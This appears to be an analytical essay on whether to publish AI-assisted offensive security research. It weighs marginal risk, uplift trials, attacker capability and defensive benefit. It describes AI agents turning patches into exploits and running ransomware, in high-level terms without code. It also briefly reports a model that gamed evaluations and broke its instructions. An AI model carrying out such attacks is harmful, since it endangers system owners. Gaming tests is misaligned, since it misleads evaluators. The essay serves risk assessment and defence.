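A post-AI baseline also needs a date. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time human experts need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous November, it had estimated eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded the earlier projections. At the February rate, the tasks models can handle would become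 nearly four times as long during a paper's nine-month review. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December, two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest simulated network the institute had built.

A paper's marginal risk can rise or fall as new models appear. If new models write the exploits unaided, the paper's prompts add less than they did at submission. If the paper includes an agent that can run on a new model, the agent may add more. The authors should therefore repeat at least the central comparison shortly before release.

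### Small increases that add up

The more serious objection to post-AI baselines is that they rise with the risk they are supposed to measure. Alaga and Chen warn that each new model may look safe because it adds little risk over the last one, while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. Their argument is about developers, but it also applies to papers. If ten teams in turn each publish something that raises successful attacks by 3% over the previous level, each can honestly report a small increase, but together they have raised attacks by about 34%. A team could also make its marginal risk look smaller by splitting one large result into several papers.

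Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with a published safety framework referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its safeguards on such grounds only in an extreme emergency and after consulting the government. From October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower them if a competitor passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar provision in April 2025. In September 2025, Google DeepMind deleted a line that had made its adoption of safeguards depend on other organisations, though it kept some references to competitors.

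The companies argue that their safeguards achieve little if an equally capable model is available without them. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds for misuse only if attackers know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and would find the two models together no more useful than either one alone. These conditions are also a good test when researchers believe an earlier publication has already done the damage. Criminals may never have heard of the earlier paper, or its code may be too badly documented for most people to run. The new prompts might also make the old tool work. In any of these cases, the new paper adds risk even though nothing in it is strictly new.

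Marginal risk is also harder to assess when there are more contributions than the harm required. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal disease. He would have become ill even without his exposure at any particular mine, but some courts would still hold every mine liable. Similarly, if five papers each supply enough information for the same attack, the attack would still be possible if any one of them had not been published. If that were enough to clear each paper, none of the five would count as a cause of the attack.

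Koessler and colleagues also worry that if developers may count the risk they expect from competitors' future systems as part of the baseline, each can behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Researchers reason the same way when they argue that someone else would have published within months. They may be right, but their prediction is hard to check, and they benefit from believing it.

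Supporters of marginal risk have a good answer to part of this objection. A team can withhold its own paper but cannot withdraw the nine published before it. If withholding the tenth would prevent almost no harm, a high total risk is a poor reason to lose whatever security defenders would learn from it. Williams and colleagues themselves call marginal risk a sensible approach in general, and Koessler and colleagues prefer it to total risk wherever AI worsens an existing danger, including cyberattacks. A fixed pre-AI baseline also distorts the estimate, because as models improve, almost any paper about them looks dangerous compared with 2023, and the estimate stops distinguishing harmless papers from harmful ones.

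Companies have also tried to limit this downward drift. OpenAI said it would lower its safeguards only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic said it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. These promises address a race to the bottom better than the slow accumulation of risk, which can continue even if every company keeps its promises. Williams and colleagues contrast the practice with aviation, where it is hard to imagine a regulator allowing an airline to cut its safety measures because a rival has had more deaths.

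The objection is right about total risk, but it doesn't rule out a post-AI baseline for a single paper. Researchers can use both baselines, reporting how much risk their paper adds to that of today's models and how far those models and earlier papers have already raised the risk. Alaga and Chen ask developers to state their baseline, be more open about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk before it becomes too high. A research team can do the first two, but reducing the aggregate risk takes someone who sees many papers, such as a conference or a funder. Without these steps, inconsistent and shifting baselines can hide a rise in absolute risk, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

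### Estimates from experts

Putting a number on any of this requires a model of how an attack leads to harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, built one at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, and used cyberattacks as their main example. They describe a scenario with a particular kind of attacker, target and attack, and then estimate four quantities:

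expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

These quantities are multiplied together, so modest changes compound. If AI brings in 10% more attackers and makes each attempt 10% more likely to succeed, the expected harm rises by 21%. Murray and colleagues further divide the probability of success into the steps an attacker must complete. Smaller steps are easier to judge, but the experts may picture different attacks as they judge them, and the combined figure may then not describe any attack that could happen.

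The estimate starts from a pre-AI baseline, which is the risk with little or no use of AI. This baseline relies on incident reports and base rates, meaning how often such attacks have happened in the past. An expert then reviews the figures. To test the review, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This gives some reassurance that the review catches large errors, but the test involved only one reviewer and doesn't show that the other nine figures were right.

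The effect of AI is harder to estimate because there are few past cases to draw on. Murray and colleagues show experts a task from a benchmark, a standard set of tests for AI systems, and ask them to imagine a model that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder. The experts estimate how likely a criminal group with that model would be to complete a given step of an attack. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They may revise their answers after a discussion. A computer then draws random values from the resulting ranges many thousands of times to produce a distribution of yearly damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion paper, applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, with language models replacing some of the experts.

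A team could adapt this to a publication by estimating the four quantities twice, once for attackers with current models and once for the same attackers with the paper as well. Most papers would probably change the number of attackers or their chance of success, but not the damage per success. Even poor estimates are useful because they expose disagreements. Two reviewers who both call the risk "moderate" may find that one fears many new attackers and the other fears a few attackers who succeed more often. Those fears are addressed by different release choices.

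Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates for advanced AI highly unreliable, because there are few past incidents to learn from and because companies and governments each hold only some of the relevant facts. They also warn that a limit on acceptable risk encourages people to produce low estimates. Researchers who want to publish are tempted to do the same. One remedy Koessler and colleagues mention is to have outside assessors judge separate events, so that nobody can easily manipulate the final estimate.

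### Trials with people

A more direct method is to measure uplift, the improvement in people's performance when they have access to AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run at the research institute RAND for the AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three simulated attacks from beginning to end. The researchers randomly gave half of them access to AI tools, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and gave the other half none.

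In most comparisons, AI access made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed the attacks. Nearly everyone failed the harder ones with or without it. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technically trained participants. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for the technical group, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

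A result that is not statistically significant can still reflect a real effect. The trial was large for its kind, but if novices made up half the sample, each group had only about 40 of them. With groups of that size, the margin of error on a difference in completion rates can reach about 22 percentage points in either direction. An 18-point gain would then be compatible with no effect or with an effect twice as large. Citing the trial as proof that AI gives novices no help therefore overstates its findings.

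Where AI helped in the attacks may matter more for publication than the overall result. It helped novices most with the first questions, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them basic skills, motivation or both. A paper that reports a high success rate might also motivate beginners, even without prompts or code, but the trial did not test this. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts. Published prompts might spare readers some of those attempts.

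The trial's findings were soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas the people in the trial had had eight hours. The researchers supplied no meaningful security knowledge and intervened only a little, when a process got stuck. No group of novices used the agent, so this was not a second randomised trial, but it makes the first trial's results much less reassuring. Murray and colleagues had anticipated this problem, and preferred benchmarks to uplift studies because a trial is expensive and its results apply only to the models it tested. However, benchmarks also become outdated once the best models solve nearly everything in them.

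Competitions provide larger samples but weaker controls. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a contest on the training platform Hack The Box, with 958 human teams and 120 that used AI agents under human oversight. About 73% of the AI-assisted teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others. The AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%, which fits RAND's tentative evidence that less skilled people gain more. But teams chose whether to use AI, and those that did may have been better prepared. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares a single novice using an AI agent with 29 contestants from the previous year, so it cannot separate the effect of the tool from the talent of the person.

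### From access to publication

All of these comparisons measure what access to a model adds, but a publication decision depends on what a paper adds for people who already have the model. The model could provide enormous uplift and the paper almost none, because anyone could have got the same result with a plain request. The paper could also provide most of the uplift, if ordinary users fail with the model alone but succeed with the team's prompts. To measure the paper's contribution, researchers would have to give every participant the same model and only half of them the paper, which RAND's trial did not do. A team could run a small version of such a trial with its own prompts on isolated machines, but recruiting strangers would mean showing them the material it might withhold.

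Even that trial would mainly inform one of the four quantities, the chance that an attempt succeeds. It would not measure how many criminals read security papers, how many would attack because of this one, or how much damage they would do. Volunteers in a study do not choose victims or risk arrest, and nobody actively defends the machines they attack. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect and counter an attack, and they note that tests of offence alone leave out how AI helps defenders.

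A trial on one day in one laboratory also cannot show how long the material will stay useful, or to whom. For the team's four exploits, the share of machines still unpatched is probably a better basis for estimating this than any uplift score.

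## The argument that adversaries already have the capability

Researchers who release working offensive code can defend the decision by saying that criminals can already do what their paper describes. If that is true, publishing the paper adds almost no risk, and even a small benefit to defenders justifies it.

The strongest version of the argument rests on an imbalance between attackers, who can experiment without permission and keep their findings secret, and defenders, many of whom learn about new attacks from published research. If a team withholds something that attackers already have, the attackers lose nothing and the defenders stay uninformed. Current models also make many results easy to repeat, so withholding one may delay attackers by only a few weeks. Proponents can accept that the attack is dangerous while claiming that the danger comes from the models and the people who misuse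 them, and that one more paper will hardly change it.

### Four premises

The argument works only if all of these statements are true:

1. Some adversary has the capability.
2. The adversaries whom the publication would reach have it too.
3. The publication saves those adversaries no time, money or skill.
4. Defenders do not yet have the knowledge.

An intelligence agency, for example, may have known for years how to open the electronic lock, but that isn't evidence that local burglars can open it. They might get in for the first time if the researcher published her exploit. Even a burglar who could have written the exploit himself would save a weekend's work. And if every locksmith already knows about the flaw, publishing the exploit wouldn't serve as a warning to them.

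The premise that some adversary has the capability is the easiest to support, because a single case proves it. That case does not prove the rest of the argument. An ITPro headline quotes a warning from Google's researchers that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". An author could cite it as evidence that a paper on generated exploits gives attackers nothing new. But the statement also covers gangs that use a chatbot only to translate fraudulent emails and may be unable to produce a working exploit. Authors therefore need to say which capability they mean, against what kind of target, and at what cost.

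### How attackers use AI now

Google reports on attackers' use of AI every quarter, and its findings become outdated quickly. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) found in November that attackers had moved beyond using AI to work faster and had begun deploying new AI-enabled malware. The February 2026 edition still dealt largely with productivity gains. By May, the group had found the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. In September it described an attacker who, according to CyberInsider, built and launched a large credential-theft operation in under six hours.

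Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used on real targets at that point, but two months later it had. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes a tool called exploit_agent, which Google's researchers found on an attacker's exposed server. The tool watches popular web applications for patches, drafts an exploit for the flaw each patch fixes, and runs it with no human involved. The server also held stolen data, which suggests that the operator was doing more than experimenting. Most of the apparent targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education.

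For a paper about exploits for patched flaws, this is very good evidence that some adversary has the capability. But it concerns one operator and one class of software, and it does not show that a typical criminal has anything similar. A paper that cited Google's September report to argue that autonomous exploitation was still confined to laboratories would have been out of date by mid-November.

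Attacks on PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, show how much can depend on which attackers have a capability. In late August 2026, attackers were using two PaperCut flaws as zero-days. After the flaws became public, security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day. A much larger campaign followed four days after disclosure. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*, reports that it reached 440 servers in 48 countries. The claim that adversaries already had the capability would have been true before disclosure, but it would not have predicted this campaign.

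The PaperCut case also gives the argument some support. Investigators believe the attackers in the larger campaign used language models to build their own exploits. If so, an exploit published on the first day could have saved them four days at most. Those days still matter, because owners need them to learn about the flaw and install a patch.

Reports from the model providers describe wide but mostly unoriginal misuse. Happe and colleagues reviewed reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concluded that attackers used models mainly to gather information, write and debug malware, and prepare fraudulent messages, and rarely for novel attacks. OpenAI had noted in June 2025 that attackers were beginning to look into agents that break into systems, and Anthropic wrote that models "flatten the learning curve for malicious actors". Each provider can report only the misuse it detects among its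 own customers. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware would not appear in these reports, so they probably understate what the more careful attackers can do.

Several recent attackers used or adapted open-source agents instead of building their own. Google found one intruder using the agent framework CAIRN against a target in the American aerospace sector. Another used a customised platform built on PentAGI, a similar tool, to look for vulnerable organisations in Asia between late August and early October. Happe and colleagues mention a third case, in which attackers used an open-source agent to break into Thailand's Ministry of Finance. Anyone who wants to publish an agent should be careful about citing these cases, because they show that attackers have the capability but also that part of it came from published agents.

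Access to models also costs attackers money. National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports Google's finding that underground prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. In one case, an attacker used a leaked credential to set up AI services at the victim's expense. Attackers who steal computing time to save money would also benefit from published material that reduces the number of attempts they must pay for.

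Counts of attacks are harder to interpret. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google counted an average of eight exploited zero-days a month in 2025 and eleven a month in 2026, with 22 in August alone. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) discusses an October wave of critical disclosures that people began to call "Black October". Lambert also sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. Defenders find more flaws when they search harder, and an attacker can exploit a zero-day without AI. The totals are consistent with a rapid spread of AI-assisted attacks, but they don't show how many attackers could have done what a particular paper describes.

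### The JadePuffer case

JadePuffer, a ransomware attack in late June 2026, is better evidence about attackers with little skill. Paganini (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER* that the security company Sysdig considered the attack the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from end to end. An agent broke into a server, stole credentials, moved to a second system, encrypted a database and destroyed data.

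CyberScoop later reported that the agent had not carried out every step, although it had made the attack faster and much less complex for the person behind it. Scholes (2026), in *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*, cites Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who pointed out that a human was still directing the agent. That person appeared distinctly unskilled. The attack stored no decryption keys, so nobody could have restored the files, and it gave no bitcoin address for the ransom.

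The attacker's mistakes make the case more useful for deciding whether to publish. They suggest that an agent had taken somebody with little skill through most of an attack, which supports the premise that the capability has spread beyond experts. But they also show how much this attacker still lacked. A published prototype that handled keys and payment properly would have supplied what was missing. The incident therefore also counts against the premise that publication adds little to what adversaries can already do, and an author who cites it only for the first premise leaves out that evidence.

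### How far open-weight models trail

A provider can suspend a criminal's account for a closed model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. The delay between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones therefore indicates roughly how long providers can monitor the use of a new capability. In October 2026, Barry estimated this delay for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

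The delay can be shorter on a particular task. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about four months later, in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models. According to Vonk's summary of the results in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026), GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference is small enough to be chance. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.3's predecessor and an earlier Claude model had scored zero.

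Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reasons to stress the dangers of models that anyone can download, but outside tests also found GLM-5.3 capable. An American government centre published an assessment on 17 September that ranked the model's cyber abilities above those of other open-weight models. Irregular's results were more mixed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed some multistage attacks but violated its instructions in separate evaluations. A benchmark score can overstate an ability if the model finds an answer without doing the task, so authors should check how a test counted successes before they cite it.

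A research team can use the delay to check quickly whether adversaries are likely to have the capability already. If the team got its results from a commercial model that was among the best ten months ago, an open-weight model can probably produce something similar now. If it used a model released last month, attackers without access to that model may have to wait about half a year for an equivalent.

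This check concerns models, but an attacker who has a model may not know how to use it. Happe and colleagues note that autonomous penetration tests needed commercial models until recently because smaller, self-hosted models were too weak. Newer research has found that small models can compete. As models become easier to get, the method and surrounding software, which researchers publish, make up more of what an attacker lacks.

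### The patch-gap study

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether an open-weight model could complete an attack at a price a minor criminal could afford. They targeted Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before it sends them to users. During this interval, known as the patch gap, anyone can read a fix that ordinary users cannot yet install.

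The researchers tested GLM-5.3 on the six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. They gave the model up to 48 hours per version and only the information public on that version's release date. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) adds that the model had a few simple tools and worked without further help after an initial instruction. An attempt counted as a success if just visiting a web page let an attacker obtain a file from the visitor's computer.

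GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. No provider's safeguards interrupted the work. Ament and colleagues also spent around $100,000 attempting similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser, but none succeeded. They did not consider this strong evidence that Chrome was safe, because better instructions or a more capable open-weight model might have changed the result.

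This is among the best evidence that attackers with modest means could have the capability, but it is weaker evidence that they do have it. The researchers designed the experiment to resemble the work of an unsophisticated hacker, but they understood the problem well and could pay for failures. They spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. Six successful attacks at $1,000 each account for only a small part of that.

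The difference between the two figures helps show how much publication could save an attacker. A criminal would probably spend far less than $100,000 to get started, because they would not need everything the researchers paid for. But someone who received the researchers' prompts and test environment could begin much closer to the point where an attack costs $1,000. Defenders need to know that such attacks have become affordable, which supports publishing the finding, but the high cost of preparation is a reason to withhold the materials.

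Ament and colleagues made roughly this choice. Their attacks on the most recent versions relied on a second flaw that was not public. They reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, and published their summary three days later. The summary includes the success rate, cost and time, along with advice for software makers, but no prompts or exploit code. They make no claim in it about how open-weight models will affect the overall balance between attack and defence.

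Commercial models can do similar work. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. On 21 patches for the core of Windows, where the source code is not public, it produced 8 complete attacks. Anthropic's generally available models, tested with their safeguards turned off, produced fewer. Anthropic concluded that a shortage of people who can work out a flaw from its fix no longer holds attackers back much. If so, a published exploit for a patched flaw makes less difference to an attacker who lacks that skill than it did a few years ago. It can still save the attacker days, and in the patch gap those may be the only days when the exploit works on everyone.

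### What happened after earlier releases

Evidence from before language models covers more time and more attacks. In *Before We Knew It*, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş (2012) studied records from 11 million computers running Symantec security software. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before public disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, attacks on these flaws increased by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

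These results fit both sides of the argument. Some adversaries did have the capability, often for most of a year before the flaw became public. Many more attacks followed disclosure, so the knowledge had evidently not spread to everyone who wanted it.

The increase does not show that publishing exploit code caused the attacks. An advisory, a patch and sometimes an exploit appear at about the same time, and an attacker may learn enough from the patch alone. The original attackers may also use a flaw more freely after disclosure, because it will soon lose its value and they no longer need to keep it secret. Sometimes the attacks lead to the disclosure, because they spread until somebody notices the flaw and announces it. Security companies also know what to look for after disclosure, and the earlier count omits attacks they never identified. To isolate the effect of the code, a study would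 have to compare similar flaws with and without published exploits. Even that comparison could still be biased, because researchers tend to write exploits for the flaws that attackers find most attractive.

Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people find the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, in RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, examined a private group's collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits. They estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, in *Taking Stock*, analysed more than 4,300 reported flaws, including many in browsers and in the Android operating system. They estimated that at least two people independently discover 15% to 20% of flaws within a year.

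The estimates differ partly because the studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart followed flaws that skilled people had kept secret, perhaps because the flaws were hard to find. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports to projects that many people examine, some of them for rewards. Both methods miss anyone who finds a flaw and tells nobody, as a competent attacker would, so the true rates may be higher. But even at 20%, four out of five flaws go a year without a second known discovery. On that evidence, a researcher in 2017 usually had no good basis for saying that attackers must already know about a new flaw.

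The guess is probably better today, because people who run the same few models on the same software should find many of the same flaws. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that Mythos Preview could find every category of flaw that human experts find. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Neither result is a rediscovery rate, so an author can cite them as a reason to think the 2017 estimates are too low, but not to replace those estimates with a number of their own.

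Rediscovery rates are also not useful when the flaw is already public, as in the hypothetical team's study of thirty old programs. The relevant measure is then how long someone else would take to write the exploit. Ablon and Bogart found a median development time of 22 days. The researchers who worked on PaperCut needed less than one day with a language model. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and produced working exploits for 948 of them, about 55%. Publishing an exploit for one of those 948 flaws would save very little work for someone with an equally capable model. Attackers would save the most work from exploits that a model cannot readily produce.

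Paul Litvak (2020) of the security company Intezer provided more direct evidence that publication saves attackers effort. In *Advanced Pasta Threat*, he searched malware samples and published incident reports for traces of more than a hundred open-source offensive tools. He found that both ordinary criminals and groups working for governments used the tools, even though the government groups could often have written their own. Tools that took a lot of understanding to operate were much less popular, even when they were powerful.

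Litvak's map shows that the groups used these tools, but not what they would have done without them. Some would have bought or written a substitute, and defenders can recognise some public tools more easily. Still, if attackers adopt public code to save effort, we would expect them to prefer simple tools, as they do. That preference would also favour agents, which fits Google's cases involving CAIRN and PentAGI.

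Software makers appear to assume that details help attackers, too. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed reports of fixed flaws private for several months, to protect people who are slow to update. The patch-gap study shows that this precaution has limits, because the fix itself can reveal the flaw.

### Prototypes that seem too weak to matter

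Authors sometimes make the related claim that their prototype is too unreliable for any attacker to want. The New York team's ransomware, for example, could not spread or evade security software, so it would not have suited a criminal looking for a finished product.

Better models have made it much harder to defend the claim that adversaries already have the capability. Happe and colleagues describe the models of 2023 as limited and say that only the best showed any potential for hacking. By 2025, research prototypes could match junior professionals, and the agent Cochise then improved at least sixteenfold with newer models.

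Whether the claim is reasonable therefore depends on why the prototype is weak. It is reasonable for an exploit that works only on an obsolete version of one program, because later models will not improve that file. It is unsafe for a prototype that relies on a model to make decisions, because its performance can improve with every model release. It is also unsafe for a prototype that lacks a component, such as a way to spread, because somebody can ask a model to write it.

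Test conditions can also make a system look weaker than it is. *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute limited models to 2.5 million tokens of output in its cyberattack tests. When it allowed more, the same models completed longer attacks, measured by the time a human would need. Academic teams usually have small budgets, and a criminal who expects a large ransom may spend more. Before calling an agent weak, authors should at least report whether its success rate was still rising when they stopped the test.

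A low success rate can be enough for an attacker who doesn't care which victim gets hurt. If an agent succeeds in 4% of attempts and failures are independent, an attacker who tries it on 50 organisations has an 87% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.96⁵⁰). If each attempt costs $5, a success costs $125 on average. Real failures are rarely independent, since one common defence can stop an agent everywhere, but the calculation shows why a success rate alone is a poor measure of harm. Google's researchers thought that, for now, agents leave enough traces to make them easier to detect, which is more reassuring than a low score.

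Researchers may reply that new models will soon make their tool unnecessary, as may happen to many of the agents published in 2024. But this assumes that the models won't make the tool dangerous first, and newer models did make Cochise dangerous.

### What defenders already know

Public threat reports that prove attackers have a capability create a difficulty for the argument, because defenders can read them too. By December 2026, anyone responsible for a company's security could have read that agents turn patches into exploits. Such a person would learn almost nothing from a paper whose only finding is that a language model can write an exploit, so defenders' lack of knowledge would no longer be a reason to publish it.

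Fasano and colleagues report that trusted organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Mozilla believes the spread of this ability is good for defenders, because attackers lose their long-term advantage when everyone can find flaws easily.

Many defenders don't have such access, and they may know that a kind of attack exists without knowing how to stop it. They can still learn from a paper that reports which defences failed, what traces an agent left, or which type of system was unexpectedly vulnerable. So authors should say what they think defenders don't know. They can often share that information without the exploit.

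### When the argument succeeds

The argument is usually strongest for publishing a study's findings. If several unrelated groups of attackers already use a method, a paper that measures how often it works gives them little new information and may persuade defenders to act. The case for publishing prompts is weaker, because it depends on how quickly an ordinary user could get the same result without them. The case for publishing code is the weakest unless an equivalent tool is already public, works on current systems, and is about as easy to use.

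| Premise | Evidence an author should cite | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Some adversary has the capability | A dated report of a real attack of the same kind on a similar target | A general statement that attackers use AI |
| The adversaries whom publication would reach have it | Several unrelated incidents, some with unskilled attackers, or a public tool that novices can operate | One operation by a skilled group, or an open-weight model's benchmark score |
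| Publication saves them no time, money or skill | A recent trial of how long it takes, and what it costs, to get the same result from public sources without the paper | The total cost of a successful attack after someone else has prepared everything |
| Defenders do not yet have the knowledge | Current products that fail to detect the attack, or a software maker that did not know about the flaw | The absence of an earlier academic paper on the subject |

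Authors will find the trial in the third row the hardest to provide, but most teams can run a small version. Someone who did not work on the study gets a current model and the public descriptions of the flaws, and tries to reproduce the result on isolated machines. The team records the hours, the cost and any expert help. One colleague cannot represent the range of criminals, and a security researcher will probably do better than most of them, so a quick success is weaker evidence about adversaries than a failure. Whether it is acceptable to cause harm that someone else would have caused anyway is a moral question that this evidence cannot settle and that needs its own argument.

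The hypothetical team that studied patched flaws can apply the argument to each part of its paper. Google's November report and the patch-gap study support publishing the success rate, provided that defenders learn something from the paper beyond the fact that such attacks work. For the sixteen flaws that already have public exploits, the team should check that those exploits run and that a beginner could use them. For the other four, if the team's colleague makes no progress after two days with a current model, the exploits would save attackers real work, regardless of how many threat reports the team can cite.

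## Estimating the defensive benefit

A paper about offensive code protects people only if somebody acts on it, for example by installing a patch or changing a setting. Attackers can run published code the same day, while defenders usually have to get a manager's approval, test the change and schedule the installation. A team that claims a defensive benefit therefore has to estimate who would act, and how much sooner than they would have without the paper.

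For a flaw that already has a patch, the estimate can be simple:

break-ins avoided = machines patched because of the paper × days gained × chance of a break-in per machine per day

Suppose the hypothetical team's paper leads owners to patch 1,000 machines 30 days early, and attackers break into one in 10,000 unpatched machines on an average day. The paper then prevents about three break-ins. These numbers are only illustrative, and the number of machines patched early because of the paper would be the hardest to estimate. If the owners would have patched that week anyway, because of a news report or an automatic update, the paper prevents no break-ins.

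### Who has to act, and what they need

| Benefit | Who must act | How fast | What they need from the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning that changes priorities | People who run the affected systems | Days if a patch exists, longer if they need a new budget | The success rate, the cost and the kinds of system at risk |
| A fix | The software's vendor or maintainers | Before publication, usually within 90 days | A test case that triggers the flaw and an explanation of its cause, in private |
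| A detection rule | Security companies and monitoring teams | Before attackers adopt the method | The cause of the flaw, the traces of the attack and sometimes a sample |
| A test of one's own systems | Security teams and the testers they hire | At the next planned test | Code that runs, or enough detail to rebuild it |
| A change by the model provider | The provider's safeguards staff | Before publication | The prompts and records of the runs, in private |
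| Evidence for policy | Regulators, standards bodies and funders | Months or years | Measured results and a method that others can check |

Defenders clearly need working code only when they test their own systems, because reading about an attack won't show a company whether its defences would stop it. The need is less clear when they write detection rules. According to Akamai's *Patch Wednesday*, defenders hurry to find the root cause of the flaws that new Microsoft patches fix so they can write detections, while attackers study the same patches to build exploits. A paper that explains the cause would save both groups some work. A security company may also want a sample to test its rule on, but the authors can send one privately.

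Developers can often fix a bug using only a crash, without a working exploit. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to decide how serious a Firefox bug is. It looks at how the program crashes, assumes that an attacker with enough time could exploit the bug, and uses the effort saved to find and fix more bugs. In early 2026, Anthropic sent Mozilla reports of a batch of flaws that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found. The reports contained minimal test cases, and according to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, engineers began making fixes within hours.

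Anthropic also tried to turn those flaws into exploits to measure how well the model could write them. It spent about $4,000 on several hundred runs and got two crude exploits, which worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's normal protections. Newer models are much better at writing exploits, but Mozilla did not need these two to fix the flaws.

### When disclosure favours the defender

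Whether a publication helps defenders more than attackers depends on what each side already knows and can do. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out these factors. It followed a dispute over GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI had at first declined to release in full. Researchers who favoured prompt release had borrowed their arguments from the debate over disclosing software flaws, and Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether those arguments also applied to AI.

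To judge how much a publication helps attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers could use the knowledge and whether they would have obtained it anyway, by discovering it or hearing of it from each other. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but unable to discover it themselves. Ready-made code widens this zone to include people with very little skill. Shevlane and Dafoe leave out the argument that another group would soon publish the same thing, because they want researchers to choose the rule they would like the whole field to follow.

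How much a paper helps defenders depends on more factors than how much it helps attackers. Defenders may already know what the paper contains, or be unable to use it. Otherwise, the benefit depends on how many more people start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. A solution spreads much faster if one company can impose it centrally than if millions of people have to adopt it separately.

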